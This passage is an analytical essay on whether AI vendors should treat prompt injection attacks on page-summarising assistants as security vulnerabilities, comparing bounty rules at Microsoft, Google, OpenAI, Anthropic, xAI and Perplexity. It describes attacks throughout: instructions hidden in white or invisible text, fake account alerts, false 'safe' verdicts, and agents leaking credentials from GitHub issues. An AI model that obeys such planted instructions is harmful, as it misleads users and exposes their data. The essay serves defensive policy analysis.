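The NCSC post offers even less support to a vendor that wants to do nothing. David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced by ordinary software instead of the model. One suggestion, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. David C also advises developers to mark outside text as data and log enough activity to notice failed attempts. He concludes that a system may not be a good use for a language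 model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

David C's concern comes from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults arrived only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He warns of a similar wave of break-ins and leaks as companies build language models into most of their software.

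Later official advice takes the same position. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities that agents inherit from language models. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC urged organisations to isolate agents from other systems, oversee them and restrict their access.

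Vendors can still find some support in this advice, because nearly all of it is about limiting what software does. David C describes the worst case as an attacker doing anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow. By that measure, an assistant that reads pages but has no tools is already close to the safest case. The attacker gains the chance to address the user in the assistant's voice, and there is little in the official texts about how much that matters.

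The known limitation also doesn't explain every reported attack. In the font test, the assistants gave a wrong verdict because they had received the wrong text, and a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have made the same mistake. LayerX proposed that an assistant that cannot compare a page's text with its appearance should avoid strong claims that the page is safe. This may be harder than it sounds, but it is a specific, limited step that doesn't require changing how models work.

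### Closing one hiding place may change little

Google predicted in its reply to FireTail that a fix for invisible characters would leave users as prone to such attacks as before. There are decent grounds for this prediction. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

Attackers who can write a convincing email have little need to hide instructions in white text. OpenAI's March 2026 article on designing agents describes one such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, but it asks for an employee's details and claims that the assistant has full authority to process them. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails. OpenAI says that filters do not usually catch attacks this well developed,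 because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

This is probably the best of the five arguments, because it concerns what a fix would achieve for users rather than what counts as a security issue. But it conflates rewording a request with hiding it. A request can be phrased in endless ways, while a program can detect many of the common ways of hiding text, such as tiny fonts or text the same colour as the background, without understanding what the text means. If vendors removed text hidden in these ways, attackers would have to write where the user might notice. That could deter some of them, or it could make almost no difference. Google's prediction is a guess for now, because the company gave no figures to support it.

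The argument that attackers will find another way in also conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's reasons for its own work on Atlas. OpenAI expects attackers to adapt to every repair, but it makes the repairs anyway on the grounds that each one makes attacks more difficult and costly. A vendor could reply that this is worth the effort only when an agent can send money or delete files, but that reply depends on the severity of the harm and very little on whether attackers will find another way in.

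### Reviewers should spend their time on attacks that need no help

Even a vendor that wanted to fix everything would have to decide what its staff look at first. Anyone can write a web page that misleads an assistant, so reports of this kind take little effort to produce and could keep arriving indefinitely. It makes sense to deal first with attacks that steal data by themselves, because they can harm every user whose assistant obeys them, while an attack that gets the assistant to show a phone number harms only the users who call it.

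The Browser Company can sort reports easily by requiring that the harm happen without the user acting. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly requires attacks that hijack an agent to work at least 50% of the time.

Recorded incidents give this argument some support. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, but notes that it would not make the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if the danger were small. Misinformation, however, is among the top risks by number of incidents, which counts against a rule that excludes misleading answers.

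Limited staff time is a reason to handle some reports later, but not to rule them out of scope. A vendor short of staff could give a report low priority and leave it open, or pass it to the team that works on answer quality.

Sorting reports quickly can also lead to mistakes, as it did when Perplexity's bounty platform first closed the HashJack report. Reviewers who stop reading once they see that the user has to click something will sometimes miss an attack that doesn't depend on the click.

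### What accepting a risk normally involves

Even if the five arguments together show that a vendor may reasonably tolerate some of these attacks, the vendor still has to accept the risk, which involves more than declining to pay for a report. Organisations that formally accept a risk keep a record of the decision. The record normally includes a named owner who is accountable for the decision, the reason the remaining risk is tolerable, the safeguards that stay in place, and a review date.

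Having an owner for the risk matters because otherwise nobody is responsible for noticing when it grows. David C asks in a post that "those owning the risk" be made aware of it, which assumes that somebody owns it. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC also wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives.

The review date matters because the facts change. In December 2026, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* by fromIT, a company that sells security services. NCSC's warning was about AI that breaks into networks, not assistants that misread pages. Still,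 a judgement about what an assistant can be expected to notice goes out of date at least as fast as a cyber risk analysis, and five of the six vendors closed the font report in December 2025.

Of the six companies that replied, only Perplexity and Google gave reasons about the risk itself. The other four pointed mainly to what their programmes cover, which doesn't explain why the risk is acceptable. None of the quoted replies identifies who is responsible for the risk, although xAI's separate address for model issues suggests that another team might take it up. None sets a date for reviewing the decision either. Google invited reports of a more harmful scenario, but that would reopen the question only if an outsider developed one.

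Outsiders can't tell from a vendor's bounty replies whether it has weighed the risk and accepted it or has only classified the report. The replies are short messages to strangers, and the vendor may keep a full record that it doesn't publish, so it would be unfair to conclude that nobody there has considered the risk properly.

Safeguards are easier to check, because vendors describe them elsewhere. OpenAI's general explainer on prompt injection lists training, automated monitoring, link checks, isolation of risky processes, and confirmation before important actions. Most of the specific measures guard against data leaks or an agent acting without being asked. In the March article, the company says that dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". A user who types a command after reading a false reassurance is not acting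 silently, so that rule does not stop the attack.

The main safeguards against this remaining risk are the model's resistance to hidden instructions and the user's caution, but users need some warning to be cautious. Although OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode says that planted text may affect the accuracy of an answer, OpenAI describes the setting as unnecessary for most users, so most have no reason to read the page.

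## The view that these attacks are vulnerabilities

Vendors that close these reports rely on users' caution for much of the protection. The researchers who file them respond that the attacks take away what users need to be cautious. They also argue that a fix is possible and that customers deserve a warning. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so it matters which of their arguments can be supported independently.

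### A stranger's message in the assistant's voice

People often recognise phishing by cues such as an odd web address, an unknown sender or a clumsy layout. Those cues are missing when the message appears in an assistant's answer. In Permiso's test of ChatGPT's page summaries, the false account alert had the same formatting and tone as the rest of the answer, and no label showed that the link came from the web page. The user was on the real ChatGPT site, so checking the address bar would only have reassured them.

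Permiso argues that such output "inherits the trust of the assistant itself". The company had earlier produced similar results in Microsoft Copilot's email summaries. It considers web pages a wider opening for attackers, because companies filter email and train staff to suspect it, while an attack through a web page only requires someone to visit it. LayerX applies the same reasoning to a false safety verdict, writing that attackers "usurp the AI assistant's authority". In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher vict0ni calls Gemini a trusted personal assistant and says the calendar test targeted that trust.

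Giving a page's text the assistant's authority can't be enough on its own to count as a vulnerability, or an accurate summary of a dishonest page would count too. The argument is much stronger when the answer presents the page's text as something else. For example, a notice about the user's own ChatGPT account doesn't belong in a summary of a software project, and the reader can't tell from the answer that it came from the project's page. Figueroa, writing for 0DIN, therefore asked vendors to visibly separate the assistant's own text from material it took from the source. That would not have helped in the font test, where the assistant wrote the false reassurance itself.

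Permiso also concedes that a user can still hover over a link to see where it leads, and that a password manager may warn that the address doesn't match the expected login page. Neither Permiso nor LayerX tested how many people would be fooled.

### A safety check that failed

The font test is more awkward for the vendors because the user takes a sensible precaution. They doubt the page and stop to ask the assistant for a second opinion, and it reassures them. LayerX says the vendors' refusals reflect a "disconnect between what AI platforms secure, and what users think they secure".

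The rules that The Browser Company quoted to LayerX exclude prompt injections that lead to misinformation or to "denial of correct service of the assistant". Under those rules, a researcher who can reliably make Dia give a wrong answer has no valid report unless the assistant also leaks data or acts without permission.

The best reply is that a product can be inaccurate without being insecure, and this has some academic support. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies (published rules for reporting flaws) of 264 AI vendors. All nine mentions of unauthorised data access put it in scope. Ten mentions of harmful or insecure output put it in scope, and twelve put it out of scope. Only one policy accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), and six excluded them.

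The three Edinburgh researchers think such faults in a model's output are probably better described as safety problems than as security vulnerabilities. They point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting spelling when a statement is false.

The spell-checker comparison fits the summary of a dishonest page better than it fits the font test, where the user asked specifically about safety. Still, a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its maker hasn't sold the user a security scanner by letting it answer a question about safety. Real scanners also miss things, and a miss doesn't necessarily mean the scanner has a vulnerability.

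Critics can reply that an attacker chose this particular error. Users may be able to live with a model that makes occasional random mistakes, especially if they know roughly how often it makes them. In the font test, however, one page led eleven products to give the same false reassurance, and whoever builds such a page decides in advance which command the assistant will describe as safe. Users can learn very little about that situation from a model's average accuracy. The attacker's control over the error seems to be the best reason for a security team to accept the report, though it doesn't establish that the vendor had promised protection against such an attack.

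### Instructions the user never saw

It also seems unfair to hold people responsible for text they could not see. Bargury, whose attack on ChatGPT needed only a request to summarise a meeting, wrote the hidden prompt in white, size-one text. The Wired report that Schneier reproduces described this as something "a human is unlikely to see but a machine will still read". Figueroa likewise stressed that the victim of the Gemini email trick sees only the fake alert, not the instruction that produced it.

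FireTail extends the point to security analysts, who review logs to catch malicious activity. If someone has hidden an instruction inside an emoji, the analyst sees a harmless emoji and is no better able to see the instruction than the user is.

The security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues hid instructions in a part of a GitHub issue (a post describing a task or fault) that the site does not display. The victim had to assign the issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which then leaked secret credentials. Guan explained that the assignment happens "without the victim ever seeing the payload" (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*).

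GitHub first called the report a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later paid a $500 bounty for it. So the need for a user's action did not make the report ineligible. But Copilot leaked the credentials without further help, and GitHub may have paid for that leak without giving much thought to what the victim could see.

The vendors' best answer is that the user sees what the hidden instruction produces. The user can see the phone number in Gemini's false warning and decides whether to call it. A suspicious user could also check the email and see no such warning there. Figueroa advises companies to teach staff that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts, which assumes that an informed user has some chance of resisting the attack.

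Invisible text therefore reduces the user's blame but does not eliminate it. This argument does not apply to the font report, because there the user saw the dangerous directions and the assistant did not. LayerX has to rely on the failed safety check instead.

### Another vendor's repair

If a competitor's product passes the same test, a vendor that blames the limits of language models needs to explain why its own product fails. Microsoft fixed the flaw that LayerX reported. BGR's coverage of Google's refusal to act on FireTail's invisible-character attack noted that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had all resisted it.

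A product that resists one trick may still be vulnerable to another. Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, accepts that vendors can block specific techniques, but that falls far short of solving the general problem. FireTail put its January results for the emoji trick under the heading "Whack-A-Mole".

Microsoft opened the case on the font report at its Security Response Center, which suggests that at least one large vendor considered it a matter for security staff. This is more informative than the repair, since software companies also fix faults that aren't vulnerabilities, such as confusing menus and poor search results.

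The researchers also cannot count on support from rival vendors. Brave publicised the attack in which Perplexity's browser leaked a login code, but Piao and colleagues found that Brave's own policy lists "AI misuse" and "issues with models" as ineligible. Under that wording, Brave might well reject a report about its assistant Leo, which failed the font test along with the others. Brave could defend both positions by saying that it counts an attack as a vulnerability only when data is stolen.

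### Customers who get no warning

Companies that use a product learn about many of its flaws from the vendor's security advisories and from CVE identifiers, which are reference numbers in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A vendor that closes a report as out of scope usually publishes neither. According to an article from the British technology trade association techUK (2025), vulnerabilities without a CVE identifier "are often ignored". Cybersecurity News argued that FireTail's finding matters particularly to businesses because Gemini is closely tied to Google Workspace, the office software they use for email and calendars.

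Vendors have stayed silent even about some reports that they accepted. Besides GitHub's Copilot, Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked two other agents that work on GitHub, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and obtained secret keys from both. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. Neither they nor GitHub published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

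Guan told Lyons that some customers were still on a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable". The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* says that, as a result, scanning software won't flag the flaw and security teams have no document to track.

These cases support the complaint about vendors' silence, but they also weaken the case for classifying more attacks as vulnerabilities. Three vendors paid for reports of credential theft and still published no advisory, so accepting the font report would not by itself have led to a warning for customers.

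Anthropic added a statement to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks", which helps customers who read it. Staying on an old version is also less of a risk with a hosted chatbot, since the vendor can update it for everyone at once. But a company could still act on a warning about an unrepaired fault, for instance by telling employees to ignore security alerts that appear in summaries. For the reports that vendors closed, any public warning has come mainly from the researchers who found the problem, most of whom had something to sell.

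### What the reporting firms sell

LayerX (2026) launched Agentic Browser Protection on 18 February, a month before it published the font report, and described the product as the first dedicated to securing AI browsers for businesses. In May the internet-services company Akamai agreed to buy LayerX, and Akamai (2026) has since announced that the deal is complete, at about US$205 million. SecurityWeek (2026) put LayerX's projected recurring revenue at about $10 million a year and mentioned its recent run of vulnerability findings. There is no way to tell how much those findings added to the price, but they were good publicity for LayerX's products.

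Permiso's report on ChatGPT appears under a banner for the company's own security product for AI agents. FireTail built its own detection for the invisible characters after Google declined to act. Malwarebytes, which sells consumer security software, called the vendors' responses to the font trick "disappointing", though it granted that the attack relies heavily on social engineering. Its article then recommended the company's own Scam Guard for a second opinion on doubtful websites, the same task the eleven assistants had just failed.

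0DIN has a different interest. Mozilla funds it, according to Moonlock's *Google Gemini vulnerability allows hackers to trick you*, and as a bounty programme it needs a supply of reports worth paying for. Its judgement is more credible because it still rated the Gemini email trick as only a moderate risk.

Vendors also have money at stake, because accepting a report can mean a bounty, engineering work and bad publicity. Commercial interest on both sides is a reason to look at the evidence directly. That evidence has a weakness, though, because researchers build demonstrations to succeed and have little reason to publish the versions that failed.

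iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* is unusually informative on this point. The Singapore security company CloudSEK hid harmless test commands in a page and got several commercial summarisers to present them as instructions. Even on a page made for the purpose, the summariser sometimes mixed the planted instructions with the visible text. A real victim might have noticed that something was wrong.

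Criminals have begun to try such attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Barracuda sells email protection, so it too has a commercial interest in the threat, but criminals rather than researchers wrote these emails.

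### Critics with less to gain

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (Security Boulevard, 2026) concedes that calling these incidents social engineering "may be technically defensible", but argues that the label is "increasingly untenable" as AI spreads into browsers and office work. The writer has an interest in the dispute, as their company had reported flaws in AI browsers and other tools. The essay proposes making vendors responsible for the safety of the interface, even in a simple chatbot, and customers responsible for how they use it.

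The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a broader criticism in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and describes how an organisation gets used to breaking its own safety rules. For example, before the Challenger shuttle disaster, data showed erosion in cold weather, but people repeatedly explained the problem away because earlier flights had succeeded.

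Rehberger thinks that AI vendors are making the same mistake by treating unreliable output as if it were reliable. He argues that the steady stream of demonstrated attacks means developers are either unaware of the problem or "simply accepting the deviance". He also points out that vendors display warnings in chatbots that AI can make mistakes, while encouraging people to hand over more and more work. On this account, a vendor can come to accept a risk out of habit, without anyone having decided that it was tolerable.

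In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) endorsed the essay and asked whether anyone would care before an attack caused real economic harm that made headlines.

Rehberger is mainly worried about agents whose output leads directly to actions, whereas a person reads a page-reading assistant's answer before acting on it. The Challenger comparison also somewhat favors the critics, because the erosion was damage that engineers had found on working shuttles, while most of the attacks at issue here are staged. We would also expect an absence of disasters if the risk were small.

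The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece prompted partly by Guan's findings, is much harsher and accuses the companies of "a total lack of maturity". It still accepts that vendors can't really fix prompt injection. Piao and colleagues make the same criticism in more measured terms. They infer from statements by OpenAI and Google that AI vendors are shipping products the vendors acknowledge can never be fixed, or at least not directly.

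None of these commentators goes as far as LayerX. They give good support to the charge that vendors have become too comfortable with unreliable output, but much less to the claim that a misleading answer is itself a security vulnerability.

### When an assistant should not call a page safe

LayerX recommends, among other things, that an assistant that cannot see a page as the user sees it should not call the page safe, and none of the replies rebuts this. The vendors can accept the recommendation without agreeing that the font report described a vulnerability. The assistant only has to be accurate about what it checked, which doesn't require it to detect the trick or anyone to settle how gullible users are. For example, it could answer that it found nothing harmful in the text it received but cannot tell what the browser displays. Perplexity's defence makes this easier to ask for, because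 a company that already knows about a limitation can have its assistant mention it.

Users might learn to ignore such a statement, as many presumably ignore the general notices that Rehberger describes. It would probably do more good if it appeared only when someone asks whether a page or a command is safe. That version would not help someone who asks ChatGPT for an ordinary summary and gets a false account alert.

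## The view that such reports need grading or a channel of their own

Several large vendors have rules for reports of problems less serious than a break-in but more serious than a harmless mistake. They either grade these reports by severity or send them to the people who work on the model's answers. On this view, a misleading answer can be the vendor's responsibility even if it isn't a vulnerability.

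Ordinary bounty rules suit this kind of problem badly because, as tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out, they assume deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same input. It is clear when a login page lets in the wrong person, but a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so it is harder to say when it is broken. Mozilla's 0DIN deals with this by grading prompt injection from low to high severity. *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide from the bounty platform HackerOne, separates AI security from AI safety but covers both in one programme.

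An example shows how much the vendors' rules differ. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The summary includes a false security alert with a phone number. The assistant leaks no data and takes no other action, so the user is harmed only if they call the number and believe whoever answers.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft (2023) extended its "bug bar", the scale on which it rates vulnerabilities, to AI systems in August 2023. It wanted outside researchers and its own engineers to have a common way of discussing how serious a report is. Microsoft has since renamed the document *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. In the version of June 2026, the rating of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to help:

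- **Critical:** the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the victim does nothing.
- **Important:** the attacker can do the same, but only if the victim clicks at least once or interacts in some other way.
- **No severity rating:** the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses content issues separately and decides only whether they are in or out of scope.

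Requiring a click therefore lowers a report's rating by one step but does not disqualify it. On this scale, an attack like CometJacking, which stole emails after the user clicked a link, would be rated important rather than critical.

The false alert gets no severity rating, because the assistant neither hands over data nor performs a privileged action. Microsoft's wording is more naturally read as requiring the AI system itself to leak the data or take the action, and its example of user interaction is a click. A researcher could still object that a caller who gives away a password has let the attacker take data after "some user interaction".

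The false alert doesn't fit neatly among the content issues either. The closest category, "Information Integrity", covers false or misleading content meant to deceive people or manipulate "public understanding". That wording suits propaganda better than a fraudulent phone number shown to one reader. However, Microsoft describes its categories as incomplete and invites reports about harm to society, so a researcher would have some grounds for reporting it.

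Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays nothing for content issues, but researchers submit them through the same portal as security flaws and select "AI derived harm" as the impact. The programme also excludes vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". That exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the example, because calling a number in a security alert is neither extensive nor unlikely. It might apply to the font test, where the victim had to type a command by hand.

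Microsoft nevertheless accepted the font report. The trick resembles what Microsoft calls input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model gives a wrong output. The severity table has the same three outcomes for input perturbation as for prompt injection, so a false safety verdict would still count as a content issue. LayerX did not record how Microsoft classified the report. Microsoft opened a case at its Security Response Center, but this doesn't prove that it rated the behaviour as a vulnerability, because content issues arrive through the same portal. The case does suggest that Microsoft can fix a problem even when its published table gives that problem no severity.

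A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that received a CVE identifier in March 2026 is even closer to the example. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), instructions hidden in files or emails could manipulate Copilot's summaries and lead users into harmful actions. The entry rates the flaw as high even though the attack requires user action. But it formally describes the flaw as information disclosure, so it isn't clear that a false alert alone would have received an identifier.

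### Google's abuse risks and its newer AI bounty

Perhaps the most useful idea for the middle view comes from Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network might let people import their contacts to find friends. Without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users. Google would want to limit the feature rather than remove it.

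Under the rules, abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so the features need protections against exploitation at scale. Perplexity took nearly the opposite view when it dismissed the behaviour in the font report as a known limitation of language models. If page summaries are an abuse risk, the fact that nobody can make them perfectly safe is a reason to add safeguards.

Google also distinguished between a technique and a single bad result. A method of changing a business's Google Maps rating with many undetected fake reviews qualified for a reward, but a report that one business probably had fake reviews did not. By the same reasoning, a method that reliably puts false alerts into summaries is a more serious finding than one odd summary.

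Rewards under these rules depended on impact and probability, ranging from a mention in Google's hall of fame when both were low to as much as $13,337 when both were high. An attack that needed "unusual user interaction" could still earn a reward, though Google could pay less for it.

Under Google's rules in March 2025, the false alert still had a fair chance of qualifying. The rules covered prompt injections into tools whose response "is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". That arguably includes a person who reads an alert and decides to call a number, although Google may have been thinking of automated decisions. The rules excluded misleading content that people generate in their own session, but here an attacker misleads somebody else.

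Despite that wording, Google's abuse programme closed Cato Networks' HashJack report, which included false phone numbers in Gemini's answers, as intended behaviour on 3 October 2025. Three days later, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google was moving AI reports into a separate bounty programme.

The new programme pays mainly for attacks that affect the victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists account changes, leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, and theft of a model's parameters among them. The highest base reward is $20,000. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

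Google also pays for attacks that enable phishing, but only if the attacker injects HTML into a Google-branded site. The injection has to persist and affect other users, the site must not label the material as user-generated, and Google has to find the attack convincing.

The false alert meets only part of this definition. It can reach every user who asks Gemini to summarise the page, and it appears in a Google product without a warning. But it is ordinary text that the model writes afresh each time, and the attacker leaves nothing on a Google site, so it is neither "persistent" nor "HTML" and the definition excludes it. This is odd, because a reader who sees a fraudulent phone number under Google's name is in much the same position however it got there.

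The report would instead go through the product's feedback button, which Google wants people to use for all content-related issues. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these to diagnose the behaviour and plan long-term training across the whole model.

News reports differ on whether Google's new programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that it is out of scope, but heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists injections that are invisible to the victim and change their account as qualifying bugs. These reports are consistent if Google pays for the effect of an injection rather than for the injection itself, so that changing the victim's account qualifies but changing only the assistant's text doesn't.

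### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, is the clearest attempt at a second channel. It is for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It runs alongside the security bounty, and staff can move a report from one to the other.

OpenAI previously excluded such issues from its bounty on the grounds that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It rejected the font report under those rules, three months before the new programme opened, so it might decide differently now.

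OpenAI's main rule on prompt injection covers an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and tricks it into "performing a harmful action" or leaking sensitive information. OpenAI names its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples of such agents. A page summary in ordinary ChatGPT may not count as the work of an agent. Even in the browser, the rule would cover a false alert only if OpenAI regarded writing one as a harmful action, which stretches the phrase.

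The rule that a hijack must work at least 50% of the time applies to the software's behaviour. In the example, the false alert would have to appear in at least half of the summaries, regardless of how many users then called the number.

There is a practical reason for a threshold. Google's staff described the difficulty in Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. When a reported attack fails to reproduce, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

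1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 50% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works 1% of the time, the reviewer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is less suitable as a measure of harm because it can exclude attacks that are easy to repeat on a large scale. If a page produces a false alert in only 10% of summaries, but 100,000 people ask for a summary, about 10,000 of them would see the alert, even though the attack falls far below the threshold.

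The false alert has a better chance under the clause for flaws outside the listed categories, which requires "direct paths to user harm" and specific steps to fix them. The researcher could meet the second requirement by proposing to remove invisible text before the model receives it, or to mark which parts of a summary come from the page. But the path to harm may not count as direct, because the user must act on the answer by making a phone call before any harm occurs. OpenAI does not define "direct" and decides such cases individually.

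Even a successful report would earn a fairly modest reward. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum at $7,500, for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and give clear recommendations. It adds that the programme covers design flaws as well as coding mistakes if they could lead to material harm. This matters for the example because the software may be working as intended when it passes hidden text to the model.

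### Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity

Two exclusions in the bounty policy that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 apply to the false alert. The programme covers flaws in infrastructure and code, so it excludes "model content and responses", including hallucinations. It also excludes "social engineering (including phishing attempts)". Anthropic had cited equivalent exclusions when it closed the font report, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* already excluded social engineering in December 2025.

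The policy lists the social engineering exclusion with physical break-ins and compromises by insiders. Its wording covers both a fake email from "Anthropic support" and a false alert in a summary. Excluding the email makes good sense because a criminal could send it without touching any Anthropic product. The false alert is different because Claude writes it and shows it to the user.

Anthropic asks researchers to email model-safety concerns to a separate address, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. As of April 2026, its transparency documents gave users another address for safety issues, so a researcher may not know which one to use. There is no obvious reward for reports sent to either address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000, but only for universal jailbreaks that produce detailed information about biological threats. A universal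 jailbreak is a general method of making a model ignore its safety rules.

One small exception is that Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A researcher might therefore get a warning published even if Anthropic didn't change the product.

In a file of security contacts from February 2026, xAI directs reports of "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc" to its AI safety team and reports of product security issues to its bounty programme. A report of the false alert would go to the safety team because the alert results from prompt injection. A report of private data theft would go there too if the attacker used a hidden instruction to carry it out.

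Perplexity's *Where do I report security issues?* directs people to its security centre or disclosure programme without explaining which reports qualify. The company's decisions on individual reports are a better guide. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, an attack similar to the false alert. Perplexity later reassessed the report and raised its classification. But ActiveFence also found that hidden prompts could embed malicious payloads, and it didn't distinguish between the two findings when it described Perplexity's decision. Two months later, Perplexity rejected the font report.

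The table compares the false alert with a more serious version of the attack, in which the hidden instruction makes the assistant send private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

| Vendor | False alert only | Private data sent without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content issue, with no severity rating or bounty | Critical |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | AI bounty |
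| OpenAI | Safety bounty, case by case | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time |
| Anthropic | Email address for model safety | Probably the bounty, since Anthropic paid for a leak from its GitHub agent |
| xAI | AI safety team | AI safety team, if xAI goes by the technique |
| Perplexity | No published rule; it reassessed a similar report | No published rule; it rated the leak in HashJack critical |

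Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sort reports mainly by the attack's effect, and xAI by its technique. Sorting by effect seems better, because a user who has lost private data needs the same urgent response whether the attacker used a hidden instruction or an ordinary bug. The hardest question for vendors is still whether a user's false belief counts as an effect.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

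The large vendors have unusually detailed rules, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) show in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a version of the Edinburgh study of 264 companies under a different title. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for reporting policies. They found 168 policy documents.

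Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. For the remaining companies, a researcher with a report like the false alert would have to guess whether the general rules apply. A company may still act on AI reports when its policy doesn't mention them. The policy of the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had fixed some, including one that involved prompt injection.

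The study's figures for particular problems are based on far fewer policies. Fourteen policies took a position on prompt injection, and ten of them (71%) accepted it. For hallucinations, the introduction gives an acceptance rate of 17%, but the results and conclusion give 14%. The correct figure is 14%, because one of seven policies accepted them; the 17% comes from dividing by six instead.

The contrast between 71% and 14% shows that the label a researcher chooses could matter a great deal, but we can't infer from it how many vendors would accept the report of the false alert. A policy that accepts prompt injection may do so only when the attack leaks data, as Microsoft's bounty rules do in effect. The false alert also fits both categories, because an attacker uses prompt injection to produce a false statement.

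Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems. The most common were lack of demonstrated impact (eight mentions) and expected model behaviour (seven), followed by difficulty reproducing the problem (five), low risk (four) and no possible patch (two). GitHub, for example, openly accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability, which is closer to a deliberate decision to accept a risk than calling a report out of scope.

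The researchers collected policy changes only up to August 2025, so the study predates Google's separate AI bounty and OpenAI's safety programme. Its overall percentages describe the wider industry better than they do the largest vendors' current rules.

### Why a second channel makes sense

If a model too readily treats what it reads as true, the vendor may have to retrain it, which requires many examples rather than one well-written report. It makes sense to send those examples to the people who train the model.

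Those people also need different evidence. Brown and Jaycox found that even a clear written report with a video was sometimes not enough to reproduce a problem, because closely related models answer differently and their tuning changes over time. A feedback button that records the exact model and conversation could be more useful than a long email.

A separate channel would also let a vendor count cases it can't yet prevent. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors monitor abuse and hallucinations this way, and restrict users or features when the harm becomes intolerable. For false alerts, a vendor could decide in advance how many confirmed cases would make it suspend summaries of certain pages. Its decision to tolerate the risk would then depend on evidence it keeps collecting.

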